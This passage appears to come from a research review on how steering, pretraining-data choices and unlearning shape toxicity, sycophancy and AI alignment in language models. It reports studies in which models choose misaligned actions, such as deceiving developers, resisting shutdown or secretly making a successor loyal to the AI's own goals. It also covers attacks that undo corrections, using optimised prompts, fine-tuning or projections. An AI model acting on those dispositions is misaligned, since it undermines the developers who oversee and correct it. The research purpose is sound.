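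The social behaviours include sycophancy, favouring certain brands, posing as human and trying to prolong the conversation. Steering against refusal made models significantly more sycophantic, so a developer who used it to stop a model from declining harmless requests could accidentally make the model flatter users more. The largest drop on any social behaviour was 76%. Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the total entanglement, measured in squared points.

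Some side effects were hard to anticipate. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning scores barely changed, so testing only reasoning would have revealed almost none of this.

The figures for social behaviours are less certain than the rest. They are based on about 110 prompts per behaviour, scored by GPT-4o, which agreed only moderately well with human judges. Siu and colleagues advise reading these figures as trends. The models tested are also small by current standards. Sycophancy appears only as a side effect, so the benchmark doesn't measure how steering against it would affect other behaviours.

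Conditional steering can reduce the damage by acting only when a prompt's activations resemble those in the target situation. For refusal, it matched the strongest steering with much less entanglement. It did poorly on bias because bias prompts so closely resembled ordinary instructions that steering switched on when it shouldn't have. Requests for feedback on a poem or a business plan are also ordinary, so a condition for flattery might be just as hard to set.

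## Whether a model should know the values it rejects

Steering needs a direction that tracks the unwanted trait, and a model forms that direction by learning from text that shows the trait. A developer who removes such text from pretraining may get a model that behaves better at first but is harder to correct. Most experiments on this trade-off use toxic language, such as insults and slurs. Toxicity is a rough stand-in for a value, but like a value it is a tendency rather than a fact, and automatic classifiers can score it.

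*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported an early version of the trade-off in models with 1.5 billion parameters. Models trained after heavy filtering of toxic documents wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. The models best at identifying it were trained on data from which the least toxic documents had been removed.

### Crowded directions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, looked at what happens once a developer also corrects the model. Their explanation begins with a shortage of space. A network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. They measure how badly feature $i$ overlaps with the others by its entanglement,

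$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j| ,$$

where each $v$ is a feature's direction, with length 1. Suppose the direction for flattery is (1, 0) and the direction for politeness is (0.8, 0.6). The entanglement is 0.8, so subtracting 2 units of flattery also takes away 1.6 units of politeness.

Some overlap is unavoidable. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, where $N > M$, the most entangled feature has an entanglement of at least

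$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}} .$$

Li and colleagues trained tiny networks with 4 dimensions on 12 artificial features, for which this minimum is 0.43. They made some features rarer in the training data, and these were more entangled than the common ones. The difference shrank as the networks trained on more examples of the rare features.

If language models behave the same way, a model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity along a direction that also represents common, unrelated features. Steering hard against toxicity would then damage those features too.

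### Adding text from 4chan

To test this, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, from scratch. The training data for every version included the same amount of C4, a collection of web text already filtered for toxic content. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%.

The models trained on more 4chan data were better at detecting toxicity. Linear probes on the activations were also more accurate in the 25% model than in the clean one. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but probes on more of the network's components reached high accuracy, and steering acts on the components with the most accurate probes.

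The table compares the clean model with the 10% model on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise in loss means the correction made the model worse at this.

| Correction | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
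| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the 4chan posts made the model more toxic, as expected. After weak steering, it was less than half as toxic as the clean model, with almost the same loss. The 10% model was even less toxic after weak steering than the clean model was after strong steering, which raised the loss far more. The toxic text also made preference training much more effective, but it hardly helped supervised fine-tuning.

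The advantage is less uniform on Real Toxicity Prompts, a second test, which uses unfinished sentences that tend to draw out abuse. Weak steering still worked better on the 10% model than on the clean one. But medium steering of the 10% model gave a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, while strong steering of the clean model gave 13.3 at 2.88, so the toxic text gave no benefit at about that loss.

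Above a 10% share of 4chan text, steering became less effective, though the steered models were still less toxic than the steered clean model. Preference training worked about equally well at 10% and 15%, and worse at 20%. The entanglement account alone doesn't predict this decline, because the models kept getting better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan text grew. Perhaps the tendency to write toxic text eventually grew faster than the ability to control it.

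Even the clean model, which was trained on no 4chan posts, scored 41.4, so it must have learned plenty of material for toxic writing from C4. The experiment therefore compares some exposure with more exposure, and it can't show how a model would behave if it had never learned about toxicity.

Li and colleagues also did not show that the correction lasts, because they did not retrain the corrected models to see how fast the toxicity returned. They did attack the models with automatically optimised prompts. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time against both the clean model and the 10% model. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% of the time against the 10% model, a difference that could be due to chance with only 200 prompts.

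### Harmful text with a judgement attached

Raw 4chan posts teach a model what abuse looks like, but they also train it to write abuse. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to teach the first without the second by having another language model rewrite harmful web pages to keep the facts and explain what was wrong. For example, a page displaying a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

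They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, gave each the same safety training, and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics. The table shows how often the finished models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safe documents and rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
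| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with lessons on why the harmful acts are wrong | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest documents made the model slightly worse than no filtering did. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. The drop from 43.8% to 20.0% is better evidence for adding good examples than for keeping bad ones, since the refusals and moral lessons taught the desired behaviour directly.

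In another variant, the researchers scattered a warning marker through the harmful documents. As the model generated text, a search procedure discarded drafts if the model assigned a high probability to the marker coming next. Compliance fell to about 8%. When they introduced the marker only during fine-tuning, compliance was about 30%, so the model needed to learn the association early for it to survive the mathematics training.

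The marker makes it possible to use a model's recognition of harmful text to control what it writes. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters by comparing models that began the same interventions at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never, with only safe text until then. Starting early with markers gave the clearest internal separation between safe and harmful text. But when the models generated text without the search procedure, the safest base models were those that started at 20% or 60%. The clearer separation helped most when the search procedure used it.

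The base model trained only on safe text was again the least safe. The models were also trained on different amounts of corrective text, but more of it did not consistently make them safer, so the amount alone doesn't explain the results.

### Text about well-behaved AI

Toxicity is mostly a matter of style. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied tendencies such as deceiving developers or resisting shutdown, which are closer to what people usually mean by an AI system's values. They suspected that models learn some of these tendencies from what people write about AI, including science fiction and research on AI risk.

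They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them 4,174 questions about what an AI would do in a difficult situation. Each question offered an aligned action, which respects the developers' intentions, and a misaligned one, which would serve many possible selfish goals. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

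Tice and colleagues trained one version of the model on ordinary web text and a second on the same text with most material about AI filtered out. They trained a third on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a situation like those in the questions and behaves well. A fourth was trained on the ordinary text plus a similar quantity of synthetic documents in which AI behaves badly. They wrote synthetic documents for only 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. They held out the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to test whether the effect would generalise. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

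| Pretraining text | Article questions | Held-out questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Text about AI removed, good behaviour added | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 21% |

For the last column, every model received the same post-training and a system prompt calling it helpful, honest and harmless.

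Adding good examples worked much better than filtering and required no deletion. Filtering in addition to this lowered the base model's rate from 9% to 4%, but most of this advantage disappeared after post-training. Without a system prompt, the filtered version was slightly worse, at 16% versus 13%.

The crudeness of the filter weakens this as a test of removal. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including any document that mentioned a leading AI company or used a common technical term such as "transformer", so it removed neutral and favourable portrayals of AI along with the hostile ones. The filtered model answered personality questions closer to chance, which Tice and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. A filter that removed only the hostile portrayals might do better or worse than 31%.

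Many of the added documents also describe an AI that considers deceiving its developers, and explain why it decides not to. Like Maini and colleagues' rewritten web pages, they teach the model what the misaligned option is while making it less likely to choose that option. This fits the persona selection model, in which such documents would change what sort of character the language model expects an AI assistant to be.

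The questions limit what can be concluded. With two options, a model that answered at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so a rate of 45% means a weak preference for the aligned one. Picking an answer in a single turn is also much easier than behaving well through a long task. The synthetic documents closely resemble the questions, and even the held-out questions cover similar dilemmas. Fiction about virtuous AI companions, which resembled the questions less, had much less effect.

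The effect of the added text survived some ordinary training. Misalignment rates stayed near their levels at the end of post-training after a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. But the added text did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned them on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all four main versions became broadly misaligned. The good examples had evidently not removed what the models needed to behave badly.

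Surprisingly, the model in the last row of the table, which was trained on extra text about misbehaving AI, ended up better after post-training than the ordinary and filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that the extra text made misalignment easier to target in post-training, as 4chan data did with toxicity. But the timing mattered a great deal. When they added the bad examples only near the end of base training, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action 42% to 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Exposure to bad behaviour can therefore help or harm the finished model, and nobody has yet explained when to expect which.

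### An attempt to erase toxicity

The case for keeping unwanted content is partly that it is hard to remove. Li and colleagues were responding to the finding that preference training had left GPT-2's toxic vectors intact. They reasoned that if training can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, one might as well strengthen it and use it for control. A method that did remove that knowledge would weaken their argument.

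Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, propose such a method, called REPO. Like DPO, it learns from pairs of continuations to the same prompt, one harmless and one toxic, but it tries to make the two look the same inside the network:

1. A small second network, the discriminator, reads the activations at each token and guesses whether they came from the harmless or the toxic text.
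2. Training changes the language model so that the discriminator fails.
3. A penalty keeps the model's predictions on the harmless text close to the original ones.

With $\theta$ for the language model's weights and $\phi$ for the discriminator's, the two networks pursue opposite aims:

$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}(\theta,\phi), \qquad \min_\phi\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}(\theta,\phi).$$

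Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$ is the discriminator's error, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the penalty from step 3, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. If the activations that produce the next word are the same after toxic text as after harmless text, the model is no more likely to produce a toxic continuation after one than after the other.

Sepahvand and colleagues then fine-tuned the corrected models on ten of the toxic examples. The table shows toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the rise in toxicity during relearning as a fraction of the original reduction.

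| Model and method | Original | Corrected | Relearned | Share of the reduction undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 46% |
| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 29% |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 25% |
| Gemma 2B, REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 15% |

REPO lowered toxicity slightly more than DPO and retained more of the reduction. It was also far more resistant to optimised prompts, which raised the toxicity of the DPO version of GPT-2 Medium to 0.660 but left the REPO version at 0.208. REPO did not lower Gemma's score on a general-knowledge test.

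But REPO did not fully erase toxicity, at least in GPT-2 Medium. In another attack, the experimenters left the weights unchanged and projected out the direction in which the correction had moved the activations. This raised toxicity from 0.206 to 0.308, about as high as in the DPO version (0.315). A projection can only remove something, so the network must still have contained what it needed to write toxic text. The same attack had almost no effect on Gemma, where REPO may have removed more.

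How much REPO removes also depends on the discriminator. In GPT-2 Small, toxicity was 0.240 with a one-layer discriminator and 0.191 with a two-layer one. The larger discriminator detected differences that the smaller one missed, and a still larger one might detect more. The experiments also didn't include a model that never learned to write toxic text, so we can't calculate the cost ratio $r$ from them.

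If REPO succeeds, the model would lose the ability to recognise toxicity, because REPO trains it until its activations no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text. Sepahvand and colleagues measured fluency and general knowledge, which would not reveal this loss. An easy way to check for it would be to ask the corrected models to classify toxic comments.

### Do facts and values need different corrections?

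Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) argue in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* that unlearning is a family of problems. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they targeted hazardous facts with a variant of RMU, which pushes the activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. Toxicity fell by only 2–3% when they applied the same objective to it.

They then designed an objective for toxicity. They trained a linear probe at each of several layers to find a direction that separates toxic from harmless text. These directions changed as the text passed through the network: in Llama 3.1 8B, most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The new objective therefore uses a separate direction $d_i$ for each layer $i$ in a chosen set $I$:

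$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\Big[\sum_{i \in I} \big(h_i(x) \cdot d_i\big)^2\Big],$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the activation at the last token of a toxic text. The loss is zero when the activations have no component along any of the toxicity directions. Applied to nine layers, this objective cut toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model.

The result shows that one method for removing facts worked poorly on a tendency. It doesn't show that the method worked poorly because the target was a tendency, since the two objectives also differ in other ways. Standard RMU uses a random direction, while the toxicity objective uses directions that probes found from examples and acts on many more layers. When Atil and colleagues restricted the toxicity objective to one or two layers, toxicity hardly fell. They report no test of this objective on hazardous facts. If using probe directions and more layers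 also improved the removal of facts, the difference in results would come from the quality of the method rather than the type of target.

Other evidence suggests the gap is less general. In a comparison by Sepahvand and colleagues, ordinary RMU lowered toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts by 29% in GPT-2 Medium and 27% in Gemma 2B. It did better than two other methods, NPO and circuit breaking, in Gemma, but was much weaker than REPO in both models. Atil and colleagues used different models, data and toxicity classifiers, so it is hard to say which figure is more typical.

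The new objective's success was also modest. Atil and colleagues combined low toxicity and retained general knowledge into one score between 0 and 1. Llama's score rose from 0.34 to 0.43, but the other three models gained only 0.02 or 0.03. The researchers did not test relearning, so it is unknown whether the objective erased the tendency or suppressed it.

Experiments on pretraining data better support treating the two kinds of target differently. Models pretrained without hazardous biology were slow to learn it later, whereas models pretrained only on safe text complied with harmful requests more often. O'Brien and colleagues noticed this conflict and tested Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a prompt containing a few examples of bad behaviour could still make them behave badly. O'Brien and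 colleagues tentatively conclude that a model may need to understand a harmful propensity to resist it, but that the same is not true of precise knowledge.

Values may be hard to filter out mainly because a model can learn them from many sources. If so, a value that a model could learn from only a few documents, such as loyalty to an obscure organisation, might be as easy to filter out as a fact, and knowledge that it can derive from many sources, such as how to attack software, would be as hard to filter out as a value.

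### Recognising a wrong and committing it

The argument for keeping the content is that a model has to represent a wrong to recognise and avoid it. A tutor who can't tell flattery from deserved praise can only stop flattering by giving no praise at all. Similarly, a model with a poor grasp of what counts as abuse may be poor at following a request to avoid it. Li and colleagues' prompt asking for respectful text had almost no effect on the clean model's toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts (31.2 before and 31.0 after), but it cut the 10% model's from 46.1 to 24.8.

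The counterargument is that a model can also enact whatever it represents, so a developer who strengthens a representation to gain control also makes it more useful to an attacker. The features that activate on sycophantic text can make the model sycophantic when someone adds them to its activations. The 10% model was less toxic than the clean one with steering but more toxic without it, so anyone who downloaded it could turn off the steering and get the more toxic behaviour. Optimised prompts or a little fine-tuning might have the same effect on a hosted model.

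The representation of a rejected value involves at least a concept and a disposition, though both sides tend to treat it as one thing. Training on 4chan data strengthened both. The rewritten web pages and the stories of AI systems rejecting deceit suggest that a developer can teach the concept while weakening the disposition, so that the model understands the value without being inclined to act on it, as an honest critic does. The argument from recognition supports keeping the concept of flattery, but it gives no reason to keep the inclination to flatter, or to train on large amounts of sincere flattery if descriptions of it would be enough.

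The case for erasing a concept is stronger when the wrong requires precise knowledge, because a model can't act on a fact it lacks. For most values, though, a model can commit the wrong without having a concept of it. Someone can flatter without knowing what flattery is, by noticing which remarks please people, and reward training could teach a model to do the same. Erasing the concept would then leave a model that still flattered but couldn't recognize that it was flattering.

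Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closest to testing this. Its training data contained very little about AI systems that deceive or harm people, yet it became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, just as the other models did. It could presumably draw on text about malicious humans.

A developer could also use a separate model to recognize unwanted content, so that the writing model needs less knowledge of it. For example, a classifier trained on abuse could block toxic replies from a model trained on very little abuse. This works better for faults that are visible in the finished text than for flattery, because a classifier would need much the same abilities as the writing model to judge whether praise was deserved. It also stops working when someone runs the writing model without the classifier, as anyone can if the weights are public.
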